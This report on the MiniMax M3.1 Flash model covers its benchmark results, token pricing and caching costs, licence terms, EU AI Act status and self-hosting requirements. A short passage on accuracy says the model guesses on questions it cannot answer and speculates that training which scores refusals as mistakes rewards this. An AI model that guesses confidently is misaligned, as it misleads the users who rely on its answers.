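The model does much better on facts when it has data to check. Researchers from Plotly, a data-visualization software company, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, built a test around a simulated wind-power company. The model has to answer business questions by writing its own queries to a database of 20 million records. Some questions are deliberately unanswerable from the data, and the model should identify them. For example, one is about the company's solar output, but the database covers only wind.

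According to 熵野, M3.1 Flash answered 41 of the 43 questions correctly, the same number as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders ran this test, and it included newer American models than the ones MiniMax chose for comparison. However, the test is probably too easy to separate these models, since they all got the same near-perfect score.

Space Bunny had answered 38. The researchers had also hidden five patterns in the data to see whether the models would find them without being asked. Space Bunny found two and M3.1 Flash found all five. The median time per question rose from 36 seconds to 3 minutes, which fits other signs that the released model improved partly by working longer.

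In a larger test, 雷峰网 gave M3.1 Flash a hand-drawn plan of a school campus and a table of building dimensions, and asked for an interactive 3D model that would run in a web browser. M3.1 Flash had to check the layout for conflicts, write scripts for the 3D program Blender, keep editable source files, and export the result. It also had to build a web page where a visitor could select a building, read its details, move the camera and change the time of day. Working in MiniMax's desktop program, it met the main requirements in 55 minutes, and the exported file contained all six buildings with the right labels. This was a single project, but it shows that the model can finish some long tasks whose results can be checked.

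The model guesses at 41 questions in 100, yet it can detect that a wind database has no solar figures. In the wind-power test, a failed query gives it evidence that the answer isn't there. On AA-Omniscience it has only its own memory, and it seems poor at detecting when that memory lacks the answer. MiniMax's emphasis on reinforcement learning may have contributed to the guessing. If training rewards right answers and treats refusals the same as mistakes, it encourages the model to always try. MiniMax hasn't said how it scored refusals, so this is speculation.

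The practical solution for users of M3.1 Flash is to connect it to a search tool or a database and have it cite what it finds. Asking it to admit when it is unsure probably won't be enough, because the AA-Omniscience instructions already include that request.

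## What does the model cost to use?

For M3.1 Flash, MiniMax charges $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens, and $0.015 per million cached input tokens (resent text that the service has already processed). Input and output cost half as much as on M3, and cached input costs a quarter as much. MiniMax claims that agent tasks cost 70% less than on M3. That is about right for agents whose input is nearly all cached, but the saving is smaller for other uses.

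### The price list

| Price per million tokens | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash, any length | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.015 |
| M3, up to 512,000 input tokens | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.06 |
| M3, longer requests | $0.60 | $2.40 | $0.12 |

The prices in China are 1 yuan, 4 yuan and 0.1 yuan, according to Caijing's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026), which reprints the company's publicity.

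MiniMax introduced M3's prices as a temporary discount. In June VentureBeat reported that M3 would cost $0.30 and $1.20 for one week, then $0.60 and $2.40. The discount never ended, and MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* page crosses out the higher prices and labels the lower ones "Permanent 50% off". MiniMax must also have calculated the price cuts it advertised for the new model in October from the lower prices. Caijing gives those cuts as over 50% for input and output and over 70% for cached input, whereas cuts from the crossed-out prices would have been 75% and 87.5%.

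This was MiniMax's first cut to its main prices in a year. It had charged $0.30 and $1.20 for M2 in October 2025 and kept those prices through M3. Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) described the cut as a bid for customers who want value for money. MiniMax's shares rose after the announcement but then fell to HK$168.30, then their lowest since the listing.

### Why agents pay mostly for old text

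When an agent resends its record at each step, prefix caching lets the service run prefill only on the new part. MiniMax bills the reused part at a tenth of the normal input price.

Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step. This is what its input costs on M3.1 Flash:

| Steps | New input | Repeated input | Cost of new input | Cost of repeated input | Repeated input with no cache |
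|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 million | 2.45 million | $0.015 | $0.04 | $0.37 |
| 200 | 0.4 million | 39.8 million | $0.06 | $0.60 | $5.97 |

A job with four times as many steps produces four times as much new text but sixteen times as much repeated text. In a long job, repeated text therefore makes up most of the bill, even at a tenth of the price.

The last column shows how much a badly written program can cost. The service can reuse its work only up to the first token that differs from an earlier request. If the program puts the current time at the top of every request, the service can't reuse anything after it, and the user pays full price for the agent's whole record at every step.

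Output costs four times as much per token as uncached input, but agents use far more input than output. Running M3 on Artificial Analysis's index used 10.4 billion input tokens and 105 million output tokens, or about 100 to 1. At M3's prices, that output costs $126. The input costs $624 if all of it is cached and $3,120 if none is.

### Testing the 70% claim

MiniMax says in the opening summary of its launch post that usage costs fall by 70%, but in the pricing section it limits that claim to agentic tasks. Caijing says in its headline that the price itself fell by 70%. None of the listed prices fell by that amount, so the saving depends on the mix of tokens.

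Suppose a job has 10 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, the same ratio as in the M3 run. Suppose also that 98.1% of the input is cached, the rate 雷峰网 recorded when it had M3.1 Flash build a 3D school campus.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | M3.1 Flash | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9.81 million | $0.147 | $0.589 |
| New input | 0.19 million | $0.029 | $0.057 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $0.060 | $0.120 |
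| Total | | $0.24 | $0.77 |

The saving is 69%, so MiniMax's claim holds for a job like this. It shrinks as the share of cached input falls:

| Share of input cached | M3.1 Flash | M3 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.1% | $0.24 | $0.77 | 69% |
| 90% | $0.35 | $0.96 | 64% |
| 80% | $0.48 | $1.20 | 60% |
| 50% | $0.89 | $1.92 | 54% |
| None | $1.56 | $3.12 | 50% |

M3.1 Flash costs 50% to 75% less than M3 if both models use the same number of each type of token. The saving reaches 70% only when cached input makes up at least four-fifths of the M3 bill.

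Typical use probably saves a little less than MiniMax's figure. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that 91.9% of the input to a free version of M3.1 Flash on OpenRouter was cached in late November, and that output made up 1.5% of all tokens. With that mix, the saving over M3 would be 64%. Free users may use the model differently from paying customers, but the estimate covers hundreds of billions of tokens a day, while the 98.1% comes from one project.

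M3.1 Flash saves more than MiniMax claims on very long requests. M3's prices double when a request has more than 512,000 input tokens, while M3.1 Flash's stay the same. If every request in the example were that long, the job would cost $1.53 on M3 and 85% less on M3.1 Flash.

Switching from M3 saves less for chatbots, and some could even cost more to run. Puter's *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026) calculates the monthly bill for a support bot that handles 50,000 messages, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Without caching, the bill is $33 on M3 and $16.50 on M3.1 Flash. But developers can turn reasoning off only on M3. If the bot ran without reasoning there, moving it to M3.1 Flash would raise the bill if reasoning, which is billed as output, averaged more than 550 tokens per message. The new model's effort setting defaults to Max, so it's worth lowering before moving a simple chatbot.

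### Price per token and cost per task

Artificial Analysis measures what it actually costs to run each model on its index, averaged over the tasks.

| Average cost per task | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, as reported by 雷峰网 | $0.51 | $0.22 | 57% |
| November, index version 5.0.1 | $1.29 | $0.49 | 62% |

The cost of both models more than doubled between October and November, although MiniMax didn't change its prices. The models evidently use more tokens per task on the new version of the index, so costs, like scores, are comparable only within one version.

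Both savings are below 70%, likely for two reasons. One is the mix of tokens, since in some of the index's tests the model answers questions without a long record to resend. The other is that M3.1 Flash probably writes considerably more than M3 to finish the index.

Extra steps would cost more than extra words. If M3.1 Flash needed 20% more steps than M3 for the job above, it would resend a longer record more often, and its cached input would grow by about 44%. The bill would rise from $0.24 to $0.32, cutting the saving from 69% to 58%. The averages alone don't show whether M3.1 Flash needed more steps.

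Heavy token use also offset part of M2's low price in 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) called the model's price per token very competitive but found that it used 120 million tokens to complete the index, tied for the most of any model at the time.

The average cost per task includes tasks the model fails. If a model costs $0.49 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $0.98. M3.1 Flash scores much higher than M3, so its cost per successful task has probably fallen by more than 62%.

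Artificial Analysis also publishes a "blended" price, which is $0.10 per million tokens for M3.1 Flash and $0.22 for M3. The blend is 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. That share of output is about ten times what it was in the M3 run, so the blended price is a poor guide to the cost of a long agent job.

### What rivals charge

The closest competitor on price is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs twice as much during Chinese business hours as at other times. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) gives the peak hours as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, about a fifth of the week. The table shows what the same job of 10 million input tokens costs on each model. The prices for V4 Pro, DeepSeek's more expensive model, come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page.

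| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.003 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.17 |
| M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.015 | $0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.006 | $0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.022 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.044 | $1.08 |

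雷峰网 wrote that MiniMax had turned DeepSeek's off-peak price into an all-day price. This is true for uncached input and output, but MiniMax charges five times DeepSeek's off-peak price for cached input, and two and a half times its peak price. For an agent with heavy caching, M3.1 Flash therefore costs about as much as DeepSeek at peak and twice as much as DeepSeek off-peak. With less caching, M3.1 Flash costs less than DeepSeek at peak. If 90% of the input is cached, the job costs $0.35 on M3.1 Flash, compared with $0.47 on DeepSeek at peak and $0.24 off-peak.

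The campus test gave a similar result. 雷峰网 calculated a cost of about 6.50 yuan for M3.1 Flash and 6.52 yuan for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek's peak prices. The DeepSeek run would have cost about 3.26 yuan off-peak. M3.1 Flash finished in 55 minutes, while DeepSeek took about two hours, and the time saved may be worth the extra 3 yuan to someone waiting for the result. The two models ran in different coding tools, so not all of the time difference comes from the models.

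MiniMax titled the pricing part of its launch post "Most Cost-Effective". GPT-6 Luna is cheaper on all three prices, so the title can't refer to price alone. It could still be true for some kinds of work, since a model that needs fewer steps or attempts can cost less overall despite higher prices. 雷峰网 reports that in the comparison published with the launch, M3.1 Flash gave the best value on Automation-Bench but came second to DeepSeek in coding.

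The price gap with the most expensive American models is far wider. A developer called Hassan had M3.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each design a web page for a product launch. 雷峰网 reported that the page cost $0.014 with M3.1 Flash and $1.22 with Claude, about 87 times as much. But this comparison comes from one small task that Hassan chose to share.

### Other hosts and later discounts

Once the weights were out, other companies could set their own prices. On 23 October, ModelIndex listed four of them:

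| Host | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | $0.10 | $0.55 | $0.01 |
| Parasail, Together AI and Wafer | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.015 |

The example job would cost $0.17 on InferenceNet, 27% less than on MiniMax, even though InferenceNet had raised its output price from $0.50 earlier that day. The other three hosts charged the same as MiniMax. The older model, M3, was more expensive even from its cheapest host, which charged $0.23 for input and $0.96 for output.

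DeepSeek's model is also available from other hosts, and most of those in Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* listing charge the same price at all hours. With a 30% promotional discount, DeepInfra charged $0.14 for input, $0.42 for output and $0.0042 for cached input. Customers can therefore get a flat price without choosing MiniMax.

MiniMax's own prices for M3.1 Flash had not changed when Puter checked them in November, but there were cheaper ways to use the model. By 27 November, the free version on OpenRouter accounted for about 93% of the tokens that Vantage attributed to MiniMax there. Puter warns that free versions on OpenRouter usually limit how much and how fast people can use them, so they are better for trying a model than for running a business on it.

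MiniMax also sells M3.1 Flash through M Plan, a monthly subscription with a fixed quota. Subscriptions can be much cheaper per token. In June, an earlier plan offered about 1.7 billion tokens a month for $20, or about 1.2 cents per million, when even cached input to M3 cost 6 cents. On 11 November, China's Singles' Day shopping festival, MiniMax and several competitors sold token subscriptions at 50% to 70% off, according to Eastmoney's *大模型厂商首次“双11”集体卖Token，MiniMax深夜发布重要模型* (2026). Subscribers get the low rate only if they use most of their quota. M Plan limits use in each five-hour period and each week, and unused quota expires at the end of the cycle. MiniMax recommends the plan for individual developers and pay-as-you-go for companies building the model into their products.

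## What does the licence allow?

The MiniMax Community License lets anyone use the M3.1 Flash weights free of charge for non-commercial purposes. Businesses may use them too if they notify MiniMax and display the model's name, but they need written permission once the products involved bring in more than US$20 million a year.

The terms below come from the licence MiniMax wrote for M3 in June 2026. Unsloth tags its copy of M3.1 Flash with the same licence name, so the terms are probably the same except for the model's name. But MiniMax has often changed its licences, so a business should read the licence file in the M3.1 Flash download before relying on these terms.

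### The terms

The licence is based on the MIT License, a permissive software licence, but MiniMax limits the basic permission to non-commercial purposes. Within that limit, people can run, copy, modify and share the weights as long as they include the copyright notice and the licence with each copy.

MiniMax defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Its examples include selling a product that relies on the model and deploying a fine-tuned version for a commercial purpose. A commercial user must prominently display "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. It must also email MiniMax. A single notice is enough unless the products and services in question earn more than $20 million a year, in which case the user needs written authorization in advance.

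The $20 million refers to revenue from the products and services that use the model. PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model* describes it as a company's total annual revenue, which is a stricter test. Under the licence's wording, a company with $5 billion in sales could put the model in a product that earns $2 million and only have to provide a notice. But all of that product's revenue seems to count, even if the model runs only one small feature. MiniMax doesn't specify which year's revenue matters, or how long a growing firm has to get permission after passing $20 million. It also doesn't give a price or a deadline for replying to requests.

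The conditions also cover derivative works, so they still apply after the weights are fine-tuned or compressed. The licence label on a modified copy can be misleading. For example, FlagOS, a project that adapts models to different chips, lists its version of M3 under Apache 2.0, which allows unrestricted commercial use. Unless MiniMax agreed to this, FlagOS could not grant those rights, and a business that relies on the label is taking a risk.

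The licence has no clause about outputs (the text and code the model generates), so it doesn't stop a user from publishing them, selling them or training another model on them. But running the model to produce something for sale may still count as commercial use, so a firm that writes its software with M3.1 Flash should at least send the notice.

Everyone, including non-commercial users, must follow a list of prohibited uses. They may not use the model, or let others use it, to:

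- generate or spread content that breaks applicable laws
- support any military purpose
- exploit or harm minors
- spread false information with intent to cause harm
- promote discrimination or hate speech

The military ban is so broad that a contractor would violate it by using the model to schedule truck repairs for an army. The ban on illegal content is hard to interpret because MiniMax doesn't specify whose laws apply, and people can download the model all over the world.

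MiniMax also left out several clauses that are common in commercial contracts. The licence has no termination clause, so MiniMax has no stated right to withdraw permission from people who follow the terms. People who break them would probably lose their permission anyway, because it is conditional, and MiniMax could then sue for copyright infringement. The result would be hard to predict, because the licence doesn't specify which country's law or courts apply, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

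Two further gaps matter mainly to companies. Unlike Apache 2.0, the licence doesn't explicitly grant patent rights. MiniMax also disclaims any warranty that the model doesn't infringe other people's rights, so a user couldn't expect MiniMax to pay if a copyright owner sued them over the model.

### Four users

| User | Display the model's name? | Contact MiniMax? |
|---|---|---|
| Student using the model for a thesis | No | No |
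| Small firm whose product earns $2 million a year | Yes | Send one notice |
| Large company using the model internally | Unclear | Unclear, so ask first |
| Cloud provider selling access | Yes | Get permission if the service earns over $20 million a year |

The student can fine-tune the model and share the result with classmates, as long as they include the licence. If the project becomes a paid app, the student has to meet the same conditions as the small firm.

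Internal use by a large company is the hardest case. Suppose a manufacturer with $5 billion in sales uses M3.1 Flash to search its own contracts. This is probably commercial use, since the company wants a commercial advantage. But MiniMax attaches its conditions to commercial use "for your products or services", and the manufacturer doesn't sell its contract search. On a narrow reading, the conditions don't apply. On a broad reading, the search tool supports everything the manufacturer sells, so the whole $5 billion counts and the manufacturer needs permission.

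Developers noticed this problem with M3. In a Hugging Face discussion of its licence, one wrote that a strict reading would require permission for almost everything, while many people thought the conditions applied only to companies offering the model as a service. The wording supports either view, so a large company should get MiniMax's answer in writing.

A cloud provider that sells access to the model is a commercial user. 凤凰网 listed six cloud companies as offering M3.1 Flash from the first day, and any whose services are large enough to need an agreement with MiniMax presumably have one. Their customers may still have their own duties under the licence, because a product built on a hosted copy also relies on the model. In the discussion on MiniMax's M2.7 page, one developer argued that a host's contract can cover its customers, and gave the example of the coding company Cursor, which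 used a Kimi model through Fireworks. Customers should check this with their host. NVIDIA, for example, describes M3 on its trial service as "ready for non-commercial use", although MiniMax's licence permits some commercial use.

### Why it isn't open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software. Under that definition, a licence can't discriminate against groups of people or restrict the fields in which the software is used, and the OSI specifically lists business as an example of such a field. MiniMax's revenue threshold and its military ban both conflict with these rules.

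In October 2024 the OSI published a separate open source definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also release the code for training and running the system, along with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Changing the licence alone wouldn't make M3.1 Flash open source by this definition, because MiniMax would still have to publish the training code and describe the data.

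The distinction has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to give information to businesses that build on the models. Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts free and open-source models from these duties if people can access, use, modify and distribute them, and if the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and usage.

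M3.1 Flash probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave examples of terms that rule it out, including limits to non-commercial use, restrictions that start above a certain number of users, and requirements to get a separate commercial licence in specific cases. MiniMax's threshold is based on revenue instead of users, but a business above it needs this kind of separate permission. The Commission accepts attribution requirements and some proportionate safety restrictions, so the "Built with" label wouldn't be a problem by itself. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

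A model that poses "systemic risk" can't use the exemption under any licence. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6\times 23\times 10^{9}}\approx 7.2\times 10^{13}$$

M3.1 Flash would therefore reach the threshold at about 72 trillion training tokens. MiniMax probably used fewer unless it trained the model for an unusually long time, so the licence is more likely to be the obstacle.

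Without the exemption, the extra paperwork falls on MiniMax, not on people who download the model. Even with it, MiniMax would need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the same guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes M3.1 Flash generally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original took.

### From Apache to a ban and halfway back

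| Model | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01, January 2025 | MiniMax's own | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| M1, June 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Unrestricted |
| M2, October 2025 | MIT, then "modified MIT" | Allowed, later with attribution |
| M2.7, March 2026 | Non-commercial | Permission always needed |
| M3, June 2026 | MiniMax Community License | Permission needed above $20 million in yearly revenue |
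| M3.1 Flash, October 2026 | MiniMax Community License | Probably the same as M3 |

MiniMax's licence from before M1 was stricter than the current one in that it banned people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. But it checked how many users a firm had only once, for the month before the model's release, so a firm that grew later didn't need permission. Systems-analysis.ru lists M1's licence as Apache, which has neither restriction.

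MiniMax began adding conditions again with M2. It first labelled the model's licence MIT, and the contributor rogeryoungh later changed the label to "modified-mit" in *Update LICENSE*. According to nnewstech (2026), the modified version allowed commercial use with clear attribution. For M2.5, MiniMax's code repository also contained a much more formal contract, which ScanCode LicenseDB classifies as proprietary but free (*MiniMax Model License M2.5*).

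M2.7's licence caused the biggest dispute. MiniMax banned all commercial use without written permission, yet initially called the licence "modified MIT". Developers in the M2.7 discussion pointed out that a much more permissive licence had been in the repository six hours before the public release.

Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, replied that the company wanted to balance open-source values with "business sustainability". Lee's main complaint was that some other hosts had compressed MiniMax's models too heavily, set them up incorrectly or swapped in something else, and that users who got poor results blamed MiniMax. Lee agreed that the "modified MIT" name had been a mistake and said that businesses would have to get in touch but wouldn't necessarily have to pay. Lee added that some people at MiniMax had opposed publishing the weights at all, and that a backlash would make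 the next release harder to argue for.

Many developers thanked Lee but still objected. One wrote that having to email for permission amounts to a ban, which makes the model unusable at work. Another wouldn't risk using it on a project that might earn any money. Several said that an employee's reassurances don't change the text of a licence. In another Hugging Face thread, a developer said that advertising such a model as open source is an insult to the free software community.

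The most extreme objection came from two developers, who argued that if someone used M2.7 at a weekend to fix a bug in Linux, and Google and Amazon then ran the corrected code on their servers, Linux would contain code that violates the licence. This goes too far, because the M2.7 licence they were discussing restricts use of the model and its derivatives, and a bug fix isn't obviously a derivative of the model that wrote it. But a company's lawyers might still prefer a model whose licence doesn't raise the question.

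Developers also suggested a better way to deal with bad hosts. MiniMax could let anyone run the model but use its trademark to reserve the MiniMax name for hosts that met a quality standard. The licence does nearly the reverse by requiring every commercial host to display the name.

With M3, MiniMax dropped its complete ban on unauthorized commercial use, and developers thanked it for listening. The commercial motive explains the new threshold better than the complaint about quality does. The threshold gives MiniMax some control over its biggest hosting competitors, but a small host can still serve a badly compressed copy after sending one email.

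MiniMax's licence terms vary by model. It released its video model H3 with open weights, but people in the EU, the US, the UK and South Korea needed a separate licence to download it, according to a developer's complaint on Hugging Face. The M3 licence has no such limits. MiniMax had not published a licence for M4 when TrustList compiled its listing of the December launch, so M3.1 Flash's terms may not apply to M4.

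### What rivals allow

| Model | Licence | Conditions on commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax Community License | Label and notice, with permission needed above $20 million a year |
| Many DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models up to early 2026 | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence notices |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash, from Z.ai | MIT | Keep the licence notices |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Z.ai's own | Additional commercial and safety terms |
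| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | Includes a commercial clause | Label needed above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus, from Alibaba | Weights not published | Available only as a service |

The details for Kimi and Qwen come from *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a post by Old Zhang's AI Learning that describes M2.7 as part of a wider move towards restrictions. The terms for the newer GLM models come from *Model licenses*, a page by Zro, a service that offers those models.

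Moonshot's terms are much looser than MiniMax's. Both set a revenue threshold of $20 million, but Moonshot's is monthly and MiniMax's is yearly. A company that passes Moonshot's threshold has to display a label but doesn't need permission. MiniMax requires a label from every commercial user.

MiniMax seems to have kept M3's terms for M3.1 Flash, whereas Z.ai applies looser terms to GLM-5.3 Flash than to GLM-5.3. A firm that expects its product to pass $20 million a year could therefore build on GLM-5.3 Flash without asking permission, but would eventually need MiniMax's consent if it built on M3.1 Flash.

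## What does it take to run the model yourself?

M3.1 Flash needs at least 250 GB of fast memory for its weights alone, because it may use any of its 428 billion parameters to produce the next token. A company serving many users will want about four data-center chips. One person can run a compressed copy on a workstation with 160 to 256 GB of memory, but much more slowly. For most people, the paid service is cheaper than either option.

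### How much memory it needs

The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights. With 4-bit keys, values and index keys, it takes up 38,880 bytes per token of context across the 60 layers.

| Use | Weights | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 16K tokens | 250 GB | 0.6 GB | 251 GB |
| One user, 256K tokens | 250 GB | 10.2 GB | 260 GB |
| One user, a million tokens | 250 GB | 39 GB | 289 GB |
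| 76 users, 256K tokens each | 250 GB | 775 GB | 1,025 GB |

The weights take up nearly all the memory when there is only one user. With 76 users, the cache is three times the size of the weights, so a busy service needs most of its memory for users' conversations. These totals exclude the draft model and the working memory the software needs during prefill.

The last row is the load that vLLM fits on four Nvidia B300s, which have 288 GB of memory each and 1,152 GB in all. Two would probably be enough for a smaller service. *MiniMax-M3-NVFP4* (2026), a 4-bit conversion of M3, takes up about 256 GB, and its makers say it runs on two B300s with plenty of room for the cache. If M3.1 Flash leaves the same share of memory free as it does in vLLM's setup, two B300s could hold about 25 conversations of 256K tokens. A single B300 could barely hold the weights and a short conversation.

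### Setting up a server

vLLM supported the model from the day the weights came out, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (which include the B200, B300 and GB300), on the newer Rubin chips, and on AMD's MI350 series. It supplies ready-made software packages for Nvidia and AMD, and a single command downloads the model and starts the server. Nvidia's older Hopper chips aren't on the launch list, and they have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic.

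The main settings in vLLM's command do the following:

- **Tensor parallelism of 4** divides every layer among four chips. Each holds about 63 GB of weights, and all four work on every token, exchanging partial results as they go.
- **A block size of 128** makes the cache's storage blocks match the blocks that sparse attention selects.
- **Two cache settings** store the keys and values, and separately the index keys, in 4 bits.
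- **The speculative decoding setting** turns on the DSpark draft model and fixes how many tokens it guesses at a time.
- **The reasoning parser** separates the model's reasoning from its answer.

The AMD command also sets the experts to MXFP8, an 8-bit format. If that applies to the stored weights as well as the arithmetic, the weights will take up over 400 GB instead of 250 GB. Four AMD MI355X chips could still hold them, but with less memory left for users' requests.

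Another AMD setting splits the sparse-attention indexer's scan of the context across chips. The model has four sets of keys and values per layer, so four chips can take one set each, but all four need the layer's single set of index keys. With this setting, each chip scans a quarter of the context instead of all of it. vLLM measured the indexer as up to 3.3 times faster with this method on four Nvidia GB300s, with 512,000 tokens of context.

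Speedups like this apply to one component, so the whole model speeds up much less. For example, vLLM's new program for the experts runs in 20% less time during prefill but raises prefill throughput by only 7%. A new attention program for the draft model is up to twice as fast as the old one but cuts the total time for a pass by 5%.

The command above suits quick answers. For its count of 76 conversations, vLLM used a different arrangement called DEP4, in which each chip handles the attention for its own 19 conversations and the chips share only the experts. This holds more users, but it depends on sending each user back to the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* describes one M3 setup of this kind that could have reused 96.0% of its input from the cache but reused only 28.8%, because requests went to chips that didn't hold the earlier conversation. It had to process 71.2% of the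 input afresh instead of 4%, nearly 18 times as much.

SGLang is the main alternative to vLLM. SGLang's documentation for M3 recommends four B300s or GB300s, eight B200s, or eight AMD chips. Operators also set how much of each chip's memory to reserve for weights and cache, leaving the rest for prefill. The documentation suggests 75% on the B300 and 65% on the B200, which has only 180 GB. A higher setting makes room for more conversations, but the server can run out of memory when many long prompts arrive at once.

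A larger service can also run prefill and decode on separate chips, so that one user's long prompt doesn't hold up everyone else's answers. NVIDIA reports that this made M3 four times faster for each user with 32,000-token inputs, on the same number of Blackwell chips.

### How fast it runs on each chip

Speed per user trades off against total throughput per chip, so a best result for one says little about the other.

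| Chip | vLLM's best results for M3.1 Flash on agent work |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 418.9 tokens per second per user |
| Nvidia Rubin | 724.9 tokens per second per user; 191,500 tokens per second per chip |
| AMD MI355X | 133.3 million tokens per dollar |

Nobody should expect both Rubin figures at once. vLLM's summary of the results doesn't give the number of users in each run, either.

The AMD result comes from AgentX, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the test as a set of coding-agent sessions with many turns and contexts of up to a million tokens, in which the server can reuse more than 95% of the input. The test's totals include the reused tokens. If 1% of the tokens are output, as when M3 ran Artificial Analysis's index, only about 1,900 of the 191,500 tokens per second are new text.

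SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a public dashboard of reproducible speed tests. Its page for the new model, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks*, has a test at 4-bit precision. The dashboard's more detailed guides cover M3, which has the same number of active parameters, so M3's results give buyers a reasonable idea of what to expect.

SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B300* gives results for a simple chat workload with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. All the tests used vLLM and 4-bit numbers. The last column is an estimate that assumes output is a ninth of the tokens.

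| Speed for each user | Total tokens per second per chip | Users receiving text at once, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens per second | 13,652 | About 50 |
| 50 | 11,209 | About 25 |
| 100 | 7,160 | About 8 |
| 150 | 5,109 | About 4 |
| 200 | 3,743 | About 2 |

Raising each user's speed from 50 to 200 tokens per second cuts the chip's total output by two-thirds. An operator whose users can wait, for example for overnight reports, can serve far more of them with the same hardware.

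The workload matters even more than the speed setting. In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Chip comparison*, a B300 handled 42,346 tokens per second on AgentX at 152 tokens per second per user. That is about eight times its total for chat at nearly the same speed, mainly because the server had already processed most of the AgentX input. At that speed, AMD's MI355X handled 42,766 tokens per second and cost about a third less, at $0.010 per million tokens against $0.015 for the B300.

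At the fastest settings, M3.1 Flash is not clearly faster than M3. vLLM's record for the new model is 418.9 tokens per second per user, 11% above the maximum of 376 that vLLM (2026) reported for M3 in September, but SemiAnalysis's comparison already includes M3 results of up to 438. M3.1 Flash's smaller weights and cache should help more on a crowded server.

The choice of software seems to matter less than the settings. SemiAnalysis found that vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM had very similar throughput on M3, though vLLM began its answers sooner. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B200* counts 263 tested configurations on that chip alone, and a buyer who uses the default settings may get much worse performance than with the best of them.

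### Running it on a workstation

People without data-center chips can use the compressed files from Unsloth. These work with llama.cpp, which can divide the weights between a graphics card's memory and the computer's ordinary memory.

| Unsloth's label | Download | Average bits per parameter | Memory to plan for | Top-1 agreement, chat | Top-1 agreement, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 129.4 GB | 2.4 | 134 GB | 86.2% | 94.9% |
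| 2-bit | 143.9 GB | 2.7 | 150–160 GB | 88.5% | 95.7% |
| 3-bit (largest) | 194.0 GB | 3.6 | 208 GB | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| 4-bit | 249.4 GB | 4.7 | 256 GB | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| 8-bit | 259.1 GB | 4.8 | 272 GB | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The "1-bit" and "8-bit" labels are misleading. The "1-bit" file averages 2.4 bits per parameter because Unsloth keeps the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The "8-bit" file, which Unsloth calls lossless, is barely larger than the 4-bit one because it keeps MiniMax's experts in their original 4-bit format.

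The memory figures are for one user and 16K tokens of context. Unsloth recommends 20 to 32 GB of memory beyond the weights, but its figures for the two smallest files include less than that. This may be why it gives 150 GB for the 2-bit file in one place and "160GB+" in another. The higher number is safer. A computer with 128 GB can't comfortably hold even the smallest file.

To run the model with llama.cpp at launch, users had to build a version that included new code for it, download all the parts of the model file and start a local server. Other programs on the computer can then send requests to the server as they would to a paid service. To process images, the model needs an extra file of about 1.74 GB. Unsloth also offers a desktop program that handles most of these steps.

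Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its memory. At 4.7 bits each, the 23 billion active parameters take up about 13 GB, which the computer must read for every new token. Memory that delivers 100 GB per second, as in many desktop computers, therefore limits the model to about 7 tokens per second without a draft model. Memory at 800 GB per second raises the limit to about 60. Actual speeds will be lower, partly because the parts of the model that process every token use more bits than average.

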